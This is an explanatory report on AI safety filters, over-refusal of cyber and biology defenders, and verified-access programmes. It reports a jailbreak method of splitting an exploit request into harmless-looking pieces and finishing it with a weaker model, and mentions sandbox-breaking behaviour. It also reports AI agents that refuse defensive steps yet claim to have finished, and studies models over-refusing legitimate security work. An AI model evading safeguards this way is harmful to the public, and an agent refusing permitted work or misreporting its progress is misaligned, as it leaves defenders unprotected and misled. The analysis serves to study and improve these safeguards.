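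The time saved may also have been smaller than it looked. Berry, Berry and colleagues (2020), in *A cost/benefit analysis of clinical trial designs for COVID-19 vaccine candidates*, simulated several kinds of trial under 756 combinations of assumptions. A challenge trial did best if researchers could set it up quickly or if the virus was spreading slowly. In those cases it prevented about 8,000 more American deaths than the next best design. In most other cases it did worse than an adaptive trial, which is an ordinary trial whose organisers check the results repeatedly and stop when the answer is clear.

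The first Covid challenge trial was so slow to set up that British researchers did not expose their first volunteer to the virus until March 2021, three months after the first vaccines had been authorised. They exposed 36 people aged 18 to 29. About half became infected and none became seriously ill, which gives some support to the volunteers' case. For challenge trials to save much time in the next pandemic, though, governments would have to agree on the ethical rules and prepare the facilities before it starts. Challenge trials would be most useful for a disease that appears in small, scattered outbreaks, where an ordinary trial may never have enough cases.

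### What current models add

The clearest recent progress is in designing binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target such as a protein on the surface of a virus. Many medicines work by attaching to a target and blocking it. Finding a binder has historically taken specialists weeks or months per target, according to Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026). In the test it describes, two of the company's models chose where on each target the binder should attach, ran publicly available design software and selected the best candidates, without scientific guidance from people. Two outside laboratories then made and tested the proteins. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 bound, with at least one binding to each of 14 of the 15 targets.

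Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports a higher success rate for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. Across 12 targets, nearly 50 percent of its designs bound, compared with the 10 to 15 percent typical in the field.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the company's models can design protein structures and sequences using reasoning and code. In the main experiment, GPT-6.2 wrote programs to create the protein shapes, while specialised models supplied the sequences and helped choose candidates. A Taiwanese news report, 羅 (2026), *GPT設計蛋白質 35個測出結合訊號*, reports 35 binders from 322 designs, or 10.9 percent. More than half of them were for one of the five targets.

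| Model and task | Number of targets | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, all targets in one session | Up to 15 | 22.6 percent |
| Claude Mythos Preview, all targets in one session | Up to 15 | 26.7 percent |
| Claude Mythos Preview, one target per session | 15 | 35.1 percent |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 12 | Nearly 50 percent |
| GPT-6.2 | 5 | 10.9 percent |

Claude and GPT-6.2 were tested on different targets, some far harder than others, so the last two rows do not show that Claude is almost five times as good. In Anthropic's earlier test, the success rate ranged from zero to 90 percent depending on the target. GPT-6.2 also did more of the design work itself, whereas Claude could run specialised programs for the shapes as well as the sequences.

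One of Mythos 5.1's targets came from the Nipah virus, which spreads from fruit bats, often kills the people it infects and has no approved vaccine. Anthropic says the model's designs for this and two other targets bound ten times as tightly as the best entries in earlier public competitions. According to a footnote, the Nipah comparison covers only designs aimed at the same part of the virus's protein, and a human competitor's design for another part bound about as tightly as Claude's best. Adaptyv Bio, the laboratory that ran the competitions, found that the older Claude models beat five of six winners but not the one for Nipah.

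### Why a binder is far from a medicine

A protein that attaches to a virus, called a binder, may not stop the virus from infecting cells. The binder may also attach to something in the patient's body, break down within minutes, provoke an immune reaction or be impossible to manufacture in quantity. 羅 notes that nobody had yet established whether OpenAI's binders were specific to their targets, stable, biologically active, safe or effective. Anthropic's small binders are not a standard type of medicine, and the company calls a strong binder just the first step towards a drug.

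A higher success rate mainly saves money. A laboratory that wants ten working binders has to order about 44 designs at Opus 4.8's rate and about 20 at Mythos 5.1's. But it can make and test all 44 at the same time, so testing takes weeks either way. Better models save more time on hard targets, where weaker models might produce no working binders.

Faster analysis can also leave the total time almost unchanged. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 a laboratory's raw measurements of a chemical, the model interpreted them in under 25 minutes, while the laboratory's own report had taken four days. Its staff had processed each of the main measurements by hand in only about two minutes, so most of the four days probably went on waiting and other work. A laboratory that adopts the model will save days only if it also reorganises its queue.

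Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, said that real laboratory work will remain "the final test" for a while (*Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program*, a Reuters story reposted by Ya Libnan, 2026). Human trials then take years, and most drugs fail them. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has worked for years to reach its first human trial and has postponed its target to the end of 2026.

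For Nipah, the hardest step may be proving that a medicine works, because outbreaks usually involve few people. Under a 2002 rule, the FDA can approve some treatments for deadly threats based on evidence from animals that they work, if human trials would be unethical or impractical. The company still has to test safety in people. A faster design tool lets this testing start sooner, but governments could save more time by preparing the animal studies and trial plans before an outbreak.

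### Fable 5 and the biologists

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a safety filter that sent almost all biology questions to an older, less capable model. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes an immediate backlash from AI researchers, which was stronger because the company had promoted the model as a tool for drug discovery.

| Date in 2026 | What biologists could use |
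|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 for almost no biology; older Claude models for research |
| 12 June to 1 July | No Fable 5 at all, because of the government's export controls |
| 7 August | Fable 5 for many more health and teaching questions, but not for professional research |
| Around the start of September | Mythos 5.1 for the first participants in a separate programme; older Opus models for everyone else |

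The first professional researchers therefore waited about twelve weeks, and most others waited longer. When Anthropic announced that the first participants had joined, it was still limiting other biologists and chemists to its Opus models. The programme at first admitted only American organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a later model that is still restricted to vetted organisations.

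Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends the broad block. The company's tests suggested that Fable 5 could significantly help somebody develop a biological weapon, and harmless research can look much like harmful research. For example, scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the germ they want to prevent, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on snake venom. Anthropic says the alternative was to hold the model back from everybody for weeks or months while it built a more precise filter. Blocking biologists let programmers and other users get the model sooner.

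Anthropic did not estimate how much research was lost, and the loss depends heavily on what biologists used instead. In the protein-design test, Opus 4.8 did almost as well as Mythos Preview when both worked on many targets at once. It also found binders for TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation, where Mythos Preview failed. This is fairly reassuring for people who had to use an older model, although the test did not include Fable 5. Anthropic said at the launch that Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, had sped up parts of drug design about tenfold for its own experts. It did not say how much of that speedup they would have had with Opus.

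As a rough estimate, suppose that 200 research groups each lost two weeks on a project because they had to use an older model, that one project in 50 eventually leads to a medicine, and that each medicine saves 200 lives a year. Four medicines would then arrive two weeks late, probably a decade from now, and about 31 people would die as a result. The loss would be smaller if some projects would have had to wait for a laboratory or a factory anyway, and larger if Fable 5 could have solved problems that the older models could not.

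On these figures, the restriction was worthwhile if it lowered the chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people by at least 1 in 3,200. Nobody can measure a change that small, and a critic could fairly object that a large enough imagined disaster would justify almost any restriction. The calculation is more useful for comparing restrictions. Blocking help with designing viruses could plausibly reduce the chance of an attack by that much, while refusing to explain a patient's blood test almost certainly could not.

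The loss would also be much greater during an outbreak. If a vaccine researcher loses two weeks in an ordinary year, colleagues may be able to make up all the lost work later, but the same delay in a pandemic could lead to thousands of deaths. Anthropic was therefore lucky with the timing of its twelve-week restriction. A developer with a broad biology filter needs to decide in advance how it would let vaccine and treatment teams through in an emergency.

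### Why biology differs from software

*Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, an essay by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argues that governments should expect a sudden advance in biology like the one Claude Mythos Preview made in finding software flaws. It argues that the biological danger is worse, partly because a germ can spread by itself from one victim to the next, which gives attackers the advantage. A software company can copy a patch to a million computers almost for free, while a vaccine maker has to produce a million doses and find people willing to take them.

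A head start also helps defenders less in biology. A bank can use one to fix flaws in its own software, but vaccine researchers can't protect people from every possible germ. They can prepare for known threats such as Nipah, but that takes years, much longer than any lead an AI developer is likely to have over its competitors.

The other reason is that the danger is harder to measure. AISI could let models attack a simulated company network, but it would be irresponsible to let someone make a biological weapon to test whether a model helps. Researchers instead use substitutes, such as written questions about laboratory problems. SecureBio combines several of these tests into an index, and successive models have scored higher on it. SecureBio expects no single clear line between a harmless model and a dangerous one.

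The main objection is that someone with good instructions still has to carry them out, a point SecureBio accepts. An attacker needs materials, equipment and skills that are hard to learn from text, and may fail without knowing why. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempted biological attacks failed. A reader of SecureBio's essay asked how anyone could prove that a higher score makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory. An official would need such evidence before blocking useful research.

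Experiments on whether AI helps people acquire biological weapons have had mixed results. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes tests in which non-experts wrote plans for obtaining a biological weapon. Those with access to Claude 4 models without safeguards wrote better plans, with far fewer critical mistakes, than those who had only the internet. But when eight people carried out basic, harmless laboratory tasks in 2024, Anthropic saw no benefit from using Claude. The groups with and without Claude both did surprisingly well, which suggests that practical skills may be less of a barrier than sceptics assume, though eight people are far too few to establish this.

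A larger trial gives the sceptics more support. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports on 153 novices who attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with AI models and some with only the internet. About 5 percent of those with AI and 7 percent of those with only the internet completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial is good evidence that written tests can exaggerate the danger. However, people using AI did somewhat better on most individual tasks, and the models were a year older than Fable 5, so the trial is weak evidence that newer models are safe.

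Physical barriers slow defenders too. A firm that fixes its own code may lose protection with every day of delay, but in biology a few weeks' delay in design often matters little because months of laboratory work follow. Outside an outbreak, a short restriction on advanced biology therefore usually does less harm than one on software defence, and the harm it might prevent is greater. That may change as laboratories become automated. Anthropic wants Claude to direct robots that run experiments with little human help. This would help researchers develop medicines faster, but it would also weaken the barrier that the sceptics rely on.

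### A delay that gave defenders time

Companies that make DNA to order compare each request with a list of dangerous sequences. In October 2023, researchers led by Microsoft began testing whether AI design tools could produce altered versions of harmful proteins that this screening would miss. Working only on computers, they started with 72 proteins and found that screening programs missed many of the altered versions. They published the results in *Science* as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025).

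The researchers told the makers of the screening programs and waited for them to improve the software before publishing. The improved programs caught, on average, about 97 percent of the altered versions that seemed most likely to work. The researchers also kept the most sensitive details out of the article. Scientists can request them from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation that checks who is asking and why.

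Delaying the study's publication was a good decision because the weakness was specific, a small group of companies could fix it, and each month of secrecy gave them time to do so. Other scientists lost little by learning of it later. The improved screening protects people only when a DNA supplier uses it, and some suppliers do not screen their orders. Requiring every supplier to screen would probably add more protection than delaying publication longer.

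## How to set safety filters that do not block defenders

Releasing a model does not end the delay for everyone who needs it. If a safety filter stops a hospital's security engineer from asking about a suspicious file, the release has not helped the engineer with that question. A *false block* is a legitimate request that a filter stops or the model itself refuses. Anthropic reported at the launch of Claude Fable 5 that the model's filters, which covered cybersecurity and biology, sent users back to the older Claude Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

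The blogger thezvi argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the practical alternative was to use Opus for every request, so even people who sometimes fell back to it gained from the release. That is true of most users, but a low average fallback rate can hide a group that gains almost nothing. If one user in 20 works in security or biology and falls back in every session, and the others never do, the average rate is only 5 percent.

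### Scores, cut-offs and rare attackers

A filter is usually a smaller AI system that scores each request for how likely it is to be harmful. The developer chooses a cut-off, and the filter blocks every request that scores above it. With a lower cut-off, the filter misses fewer harmful requests but blocks more harmless ones. A more accurate filter can reduce both kinds of error.

As an invented example, suppose people send a model a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful.

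| Cut-off | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless share of all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 300 | 999 | 59 percent |
| 70 | 50 | 9,990 | 91 percent |
| 50 | 10 | 49,950 | 98 percent |

With the cut-off at 70, the filter catches 95 percent of harmful requests and blocks only 1 percent of harmless ones. But about ten of every eleven requests it blocks are harmless, because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1.

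A filter can block many more harmless requests than harmful ones without being too strict. Lowering the cut-off from 90 to 70 blocks 36 harmless requests for each extra harmful one it catches. Lowering it again to 50 blocks about 1,000 for each. If a missed harmful request does 200 times as much damage on average as a false block, only the first change is worthwhile. At that ratio, the developer should block a request when the chance that it is harmful exceeds about 0.5 percent.

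The figure of 200 depends on what else people can use. A good fallback model reduces the damage from a false block, while an open-weight model that would give an attacker the same help reduces the benefit of blocking.

Developers can also filter in two stages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes a probe that reads the model's internal activity and picks out anything related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines only that traffic, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block it. Suppose the first stage in the example sends 50,000 requests to the second, including all 1,000 harmful ones. If the second stage were wrong about 1 percent of the harmless ones, it would block 490 of them instead of 9,990.

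The second stage will probably make more mistakes than that, because most of the harmless requests that reach it come from people doing security work, whose requests resemble an attacker's. If it wrongly blocks 10 percent of the harmless requests, it stops 4,900, nearly all from the people the developer most wants to help.

### What a safety margin is for

A *safety margin* is the set of probably harmless requests that a filter deliberately blocks to miss fewer harmful ones. After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published the four categories its cyber filter was meant to tell apart.

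| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised trial attacks), writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known defenders |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a margin |
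| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, incident response, analysing malware | Allow |

Blocking a hospital's request for help with an intrusion is a false block by Anthropic's own definition, because the filter is not supposed to stop that work.

The margin also helps against jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get round a filter. Many jailbreaks work only on a narrow kind of request. Anthropic argues that a wide margin limits a minor jailbreak to the band of probably harmless requests, whereas the same jailbreak might produce something dangerous if there were no margin. Anthropic classed the method that led to the June suspension as minor.

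A more capable model justifies a wider margin because a harmful request that the filter misses can do more damage. Anthropic therefore gave Fable 5.1 a wider margin than the less capable Claude Opus 5. But this means defenders meet the most false blocks on the model that could help them most. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 blocked less defensive coding than Fable 5.1, but its filter missed some of the prohibited searches for flaws in compiled programs. Attackers often have to work from compiled programs because they lack the source code.

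### Refusals in a student defence competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse people who are plainly defenders. It used 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which American student teams protect live systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. Three models from 2024 answered the requests, and a program searched their answers for typical refusal phrases. The program counted outright refusals, deflections such as advice to consult a professional, and vague answers that avoided the useful details.

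The models refused 12.2 percent of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 percent, GPT-4o 10.2 percent and the open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6 percent. The rate depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing off ways into a computer) | 43.8 percent |
| Malware analysis | 34.3 percent |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7 percent |
| Incident response | 18.9 percent |
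| Log analysis | None |

The models refused 30.5 percent of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 percent of the rest. Campbell and colleagues could predict refusals much better from a numerical representation of a request's whole meaning than from its suspicious words, so the models were not simply matching keywords. Apparently they had learned to avoid anything close in meaning to an attack, which affects defenders because they have to talk about attacks.

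The models refused 21.8 percent of requests in which students stated their authorisation, for example by saying that they were on the defending team, and 11.6 percent of the others. One explanation is that students mentioned their authorisation mainly when a request sounded suspicious. To check, the researchers rewrote refused requests without the statement, and the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7 percent. The percentages imply a difference of only about eleven refusals, and some of those requests might have succeeded on a second try with the original wording. The 50 percent refusal rate for requests that combined suspicious words with a claim of authorisation is based on about ten conversations.

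The evidence is enough to show that stating one's authorisation didn't reliably help. Models that believed such statements could be misled by attackers, who can type the same words. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5, and reported this as a weakness. Developers need a way to check such claims outside the conversation.

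The refusal rates themselves are probably out of date. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without its filters or special instructions, the model refused none of a set of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Those requests covered many subjects besides security, so the result is not directly comparable. But it suggests that when defenders use the newest models, the filter is now more likely to block them than the model is to refuse. This is helpful because a developer can adjust a filter without retraining the model.

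### When a refusal comes during an attack

An automated defender often can't respond to a refusal as a person would, by rewording the request, adding details or doing the job by hand. Campbell and colleagues describe an AI agent that detects an intrusion, analyses the malware and hardens the system. If the model refuses one of these steps, the agent may leave the system exposed and still report that it has finished. The agent's standing instructions are also likely to say that it is authorised to do security work, and such statements made refusal more likely in the competition.

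At the competition's refusal rates, an agent that tries each task once would avoid refusal on both malware analysis and hardening only 37 percent of the time. A person who could try three wordings of each request would succeed about 88 percent of the time, if each wording had the same, independent chance of being accepted. In practice, a model that refuses one wording is probably more likely to refuse the others, but the agent is still worse off than the person. Developers should at least make defensive agents stop and alert a person when a model refuses a request.

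In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026), who writes for the technology company Cisco's security research group, Talos, complains that safety filters slow down human responders. The "safety penalty" is the time a security team loses when a filter stops legitimate work. His main example is the Hugging Face break-in, where safeguards on a commercial model blocked the investigation. Bianco adds that switching to an open-weight model delayed the company's response, and that most organisations could not have switched so quickly because hosting such models is not their business.

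He advises security teams to track how often their models refuse requests and to have a fallback model ready. Both precautions are sensible whether or not the filters are justified. His claim that the safeguards are a bug for defenders is less convincing, because the developer sees only the request, and an attacker can send the same one. His case also doesn't show how often models refuse responders during real incidents. Hugging Face is only one company, and teams could use the refusal counts he recommends to check whether its experience was typical.

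### Five features of a request

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose, in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, ignoring a request's stated purpose, which is easy to fake, and judging what the request would do. Most of the team works at Irregular, an AI security company. They found that three leading models refused one request but complied with another that asked for exactly the same actions after a different introduction.

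Their framework rates each request on five features. The table applies it to one of their harmless examples, in which an employee asks a model to review the company's cloud permissions and draft a version that removes unnecessary access.

| Feature | What it measures | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the answer would carry out | Almost none |
| Offensive risk | How much harm could follow | Negligible |
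| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer supplies | One to three years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve protection | Significant |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often defenders ask for this | Occasional |

Linder and colleagues supplied the ratings for risk and frequency, and the other three ratings are illustrative. The request passes even the strictest of their sample policies, which allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. Tightening permissions is a form of system hardening, the task the models in the competition refused most often.

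Small changes to a request can alter how much it helps an attack. Asking a model to scan one's own code for common flaws contributes little, while asking it to write an exploit for each flaw contributes much more. A filter that bans the whole subject would block both requests.

Expected frequency is closely related to the base rate. Suppose 5,000 defenders and ten attackers send a certain kind of request each month. About 0.2 percent of these requests are harmful, which is below the 0.5 percent threshold in the earlier example, so the filter should allow them. If only 500 defenders send such requests, about 2 percent are harmful and the filter should block them. This calculation needs the frequency of illegitimate use, which Linder and colleagues suggest adding in future. They also say developers should take frequencies from data, because experts tend to judge them from their own jobs.

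The framework doesn't yet include an automatic way to rate requests, and experts sometimes disagreed about the ratings. A more serious problem is that an attacker can divide a forbidden task into pieces that each look harmless. Testers from Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours trying to get exploits out of Fable 5.1 and never got a complete one from that model alone. But in ten sessions they obtained useful pieces by asking for them separately, and in four of those they got an exploit after a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects weaker models could do about as well unaided.

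Monitoring whole conversations can catch some misuse that a filter misses when it checks one request at a time. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation for signs of misuse just after it replies. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1 percent of conversations, this caught 78 percent of those that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the most serious ones. A false alarm from this monitoring takes up a reviewer's time but doesn't delay the user. Developers could therefore rely on monitoring for requests of modest risk and block only those where even one answer could do great damage.

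### How Anthropic adjusted Fable's filters

Anthropic has changed the filters on its Fable models several times since June. The table combines its announcements with a November news report, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect on blocks | Evidence on missed harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launched with a wide margin | Fallbacks in under 5 percent of sessions | No progress on cyber tests that made no attempt to evade the filter |
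| 1 July | New filter after the suspension | More false blocks in coding and debugging, with no figure | Blocked the reported bypass in over 99 percent of cases |
| 7 August | Narrower biology filter | About 85 percent fewer biology fallbacks | A check that it still generally caught risky requests, with no figure |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | About 60 percent fewer cyber interventions per coding session | Caught essentially all harmful examples in Anthropic's own test |
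| November | Fable 5.2 | 55 percent fewer blocked requests in early tests | Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as before |

The launch average hid large differences between subjects. An unsigned outside test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5, and the filter blocked 43 of them. It blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, but only 11 of 15 on virology. It blocked none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. Opus 4.8 answered every question. The test was small and covered a single point in time, but a difference between 15 out of 15 and none is unlikely to be luck. In Anthropic's coding tool, the blocks appeared as errors instead of fallbacks to Opus, and one such error could halt a whole group of agents, according to the test's write-up.

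To narrow the biology filter, Anthropic rewrote the rules for which requests it should catch, describing harmless uses in detail. The company asked experts to comment, made new training examples from the rules and retrained the filter. The change helped patients and students much more than vaccine researchers, whose requests still went to an Opus model.

The 60 percent fall for Fable 5.1 came partly from a more accurate filter and partly from a new rule that allows users to search source code for flaws. Anthropic still redirects penetration testing, exploit writing and searches of compiled programs. The new rule probably helps defenders a great deal, but it is not evidence of how well the filter recognises attacks. If Anthropic measured the fall from the stricter July filter, some of it also reversed the increase in July.

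Developers face commercial pressure to reduce these blocks. The founder of a company that directs customers' requests to different AI models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). A defender who switches to a model with fewer safeguards faces fewer false blocks, but the original developer gains no protection from driving that person away.

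None of the headline percentages includes the rate of missed harms in real use, and without that rate nobody can tell whether a filter is better or just looser. In the invented example, raising the cut-off from 70 to 90 reduces false blocks by 90 percent, a larger reduction than any Anthropic has announced, but it also lets through six times as many harmful requests.

Anthropic has published some reassuring evidence. Fable 5.1 was about as hard for an automated attacker to get round as Fable 5, and outside testers found no jailbreak that worked across many kinds of attack. But a test in which the filter catches essentially everything is too easy to show whether the next version is slightly weaker. Zhang and colleagues also report that, since June, their monitoring has found large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. They don't say how much of it involved cyberattacks or biology, but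 the finding is a good reason not to assume that a filter with a perfect test score stops all misuse in practice.

### What to measure before and after a change

A developer can run a new filter alongside the old one on the same traffic for a week or two before allowing the new one to block anything. Comparing the two would provide most of the figures that Anthropic's announcements lack:

- The false-block rate for each kind of defensive work, especially hardening, malware analysis and incident response, along with the number of requests tested. If a filter blocks 4 percent of 1,000 such requests, the margin of error is about 1.2 percentage points.
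- The share of harmful test requests that each filter misses. The test should include new examples that the developer didn't use in training, and attempts by skilled people to get round the filter.
- The number of blocks that disappeared because the developer changed the rules, separately from those that disappeared because the filter became more accurate.
- How often the fallback model completed the task, how much time the user lost, and how many automated jobs failed without alerting anyone.
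- The refusal rate for the same requests with and without a statement of authorisation.

The developer should repeat these measurements after the change, since both defenders and attackers will alter what they ask. It can publish the rates while withholding the test requests and the exact cut-off, which would help people evade the filter.

Missed harms in real traffic are the hardest to count. In the invented example, a filter with the cut-off at 70 allows about 989,000 requests, of which 50 are harmful. A random sample of 10,000 allowed requests would probably contain one harmful request or none. Reviewers should concentrate on requests that scored just below the cut-off and on conversations that a separate monitor flagged, while checking a smaller random sample for attacks that neither system recognised. To help measure false blocks, security teams could pool the refusal counts that Bianco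 recommends keeping, so the public would not have to rely entirely on developers' own figures.

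## How to verify defenders and give them fuller access

A safety filter screens requests by their content, but a hospital's security engineer and a criminal may type the same words. With *verified access*, a developer checks who people are and what they want the model for, then gives them fuller access than the public gets. Companies often call this "trusted access".

In February, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a scheme based on identity checks, with a separate invitation-only programme for teams that needed more permissive models. Anthropic instead chose its own partners for Project Glasswing in April, starting with 11 large organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. In June it added about 150 more, including power, water and healthcare companies, according to SiliconANGLE's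 *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

A developer that chooses its own partners can move quickly and give the model first to organisations where one repair can protect millions of people. But it will miss organisations it doesn't know about. On 6 October Anthropic began accepting applications for three levels of access to its Mythos models, and said that Glasswing members would move to the highest level.

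### What each level opens

OpenAI now calls its programme Daybreak. In August it introduced two levels, Blue and Red, as The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels* reported. The table compares them with the levels in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as the terms stood in early December 2026.

| Level | Who can apply | Main work it opens | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
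| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Two days |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised trial attacks, writing exploits | Two weeks, but running late |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Trial attacks on critical systems such as power grids | None |
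| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking patches | None stated |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised trial attacks, writing exploits | None stated |

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the differences between access levels with a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a working exploit and instead offered a program to check for vulnerable versions. It wrote the exploit for a verified defender, since a security team can use one on a test copy to confirm that a patch works, but it still refused to run the exploit against a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for a smaller group, also ran the exploit against a live server.

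Both companies put incident response at the lowest level, which is sensible because a team under attack can't wait weeks for approval. They differ in which models that level covers. Anthropic's Defense Access includes its strongest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. OpenAI relaxes its safeguards for Blue members on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but keeps the standard ones on GPT-6.2 Astra. A hospital with Blue access therefore faces the same filters as the public on the model that might help it most. OpenAI says it is working to extend the relaxed safeguards on Astra to Blue members.

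### What applicants have to prove

Anthropic asks individuals for a physical government identity document and sometimes a live selfie. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Applicants also describe their security work. OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid account and a hardware security key, a small device that a thief would need in addition to any password.

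Anthropic asks for much more before it allows trial attacks. A company's own testing team has to show that the company runs a serious security programme, for example with a recognised security certificate. It must also show that its testers are skilled, and confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A security firm can qualify with a single strong credential, such as a testing accreditation or recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A small firm without one needs all of the following:

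- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
- two testers with recognised certificates
- a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months

Most of these documents cover what an applicant has done before, so they can't establish that its next request will be authorised. Anthropic also relies on organisations to attest that they have security controls, such as background checks and limits on outgoing network connections for teams doing trial attacks. A false attestation might go unnoticed until something went wrong.

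### Monitoring and withdrawal

Both companies therefore monitor how members use the models. Anthropic keeps conversations with its Mythos models for 30 days by default, and its staff can review those that automatic monitoring flags. This can be a problem for a hospital or bank, because an investigation into a break-in may involve confidential records. Some organisations are already exempt from data retention and can remain exempt for internal work. Anthropic plans to let others store the conversations in cloud systems they control.

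Keeping usage records for thirty days is a reasonable compromise, but it limits later investigations. If a victim discovers a break-in after two months, the records of how the attacker used the model may be gone unless monitoring flagged them at the time.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, in its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. A rejected applicant can apply again after seven days, but the terms describe no appeal. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, an August thread on OpenAI's forum, verified users reported losing their Blue access for no obvious reason. One had received a welcome message only a day earlier, and another suspected a technical fault.

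A developer should suspend an account immediately if it appears to have been stolen. For an expired document or a missing security setting, the developer should give notice and a reason. It also needs staff who can restore access within hours, because a mistaken suspension during an attack could do more damage than a delay in approving a defender.

### A framework for biological tools

Carter and Butchello (2026) propose a general rule for access to AI tools trained on biological data, such as programs that design proteins. The proof demanded of a user depends on how much the tool could help somebody do harm, and on whether the user downloads it or uses it on the developer's computers. They wrote the paper, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

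| Risk | Example of a tool | Who may download it | Who may use it on the developer's computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Predicts whether proteins attach to each other | Everyone | Everyone |
| Low | Learns from many kinds of protein or gene sequence, without laboratory validation | Identified, legitimate users | Everyone |
| Medium | Redesigns a gene-therapy virus to evade immunity | Those who also have a reason to use it | Identified, legitimate users |
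| High | Learns from the genomes of dangerous germs, with laboratory results on variants | Those with a specific project that needs it | Those who also have a reason to use it |

An institutional email address may be enough to identify a legitimate user. To confirm the user's reason for wanting access, the developer might hold a video call or check an identity document, and look for publications or other links to science. To verify a specific project, it would check the funding or contact a colleague who knows the plans.

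Users need to prove less when the tool stays on the developer's computers, because the developer can watch for misuse and keep the safeguards in place. Carter and Butchello add that this arrangement can widen access, since many scientists lack the equipment or skill to run a downloaded model. This is a good principle for any dual-use system, but developers still have no established method for assigning the risk levels.

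The checks also require staff that a university laboratory may not have, so Carter and Butchello recommend that shared platforms handle the checks. One person they interviewed warned that some scientists may not want to identify themselves because they fear their research interests would make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

The companies' own biology programmes are narrower than the NTI framework. Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government, and researchers can now apply through it for access to Mythos 5.2. OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program is only for selected institutions with service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety, security and intended use, and still blocks help with weapons.

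A service agreement mainly shows that an institution is a customer, and the NTI framework doesn't treat that as evidence of legitimacy. A university laboratory without an agreement may be just as careful, and OpenAI could let it apply with the same evidence as customers.

### Why admission is not enough

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, uses the term *differential access* for a strategy of giving defenders an advantage in cybersecurity by influencing who can use advanced AI capabilities. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* recommends that developers promote low-risk capabilities to everyone, manage access to medium-risk ones, and deny access to the most dangerous ones by default, with exceptions for selected defenders.

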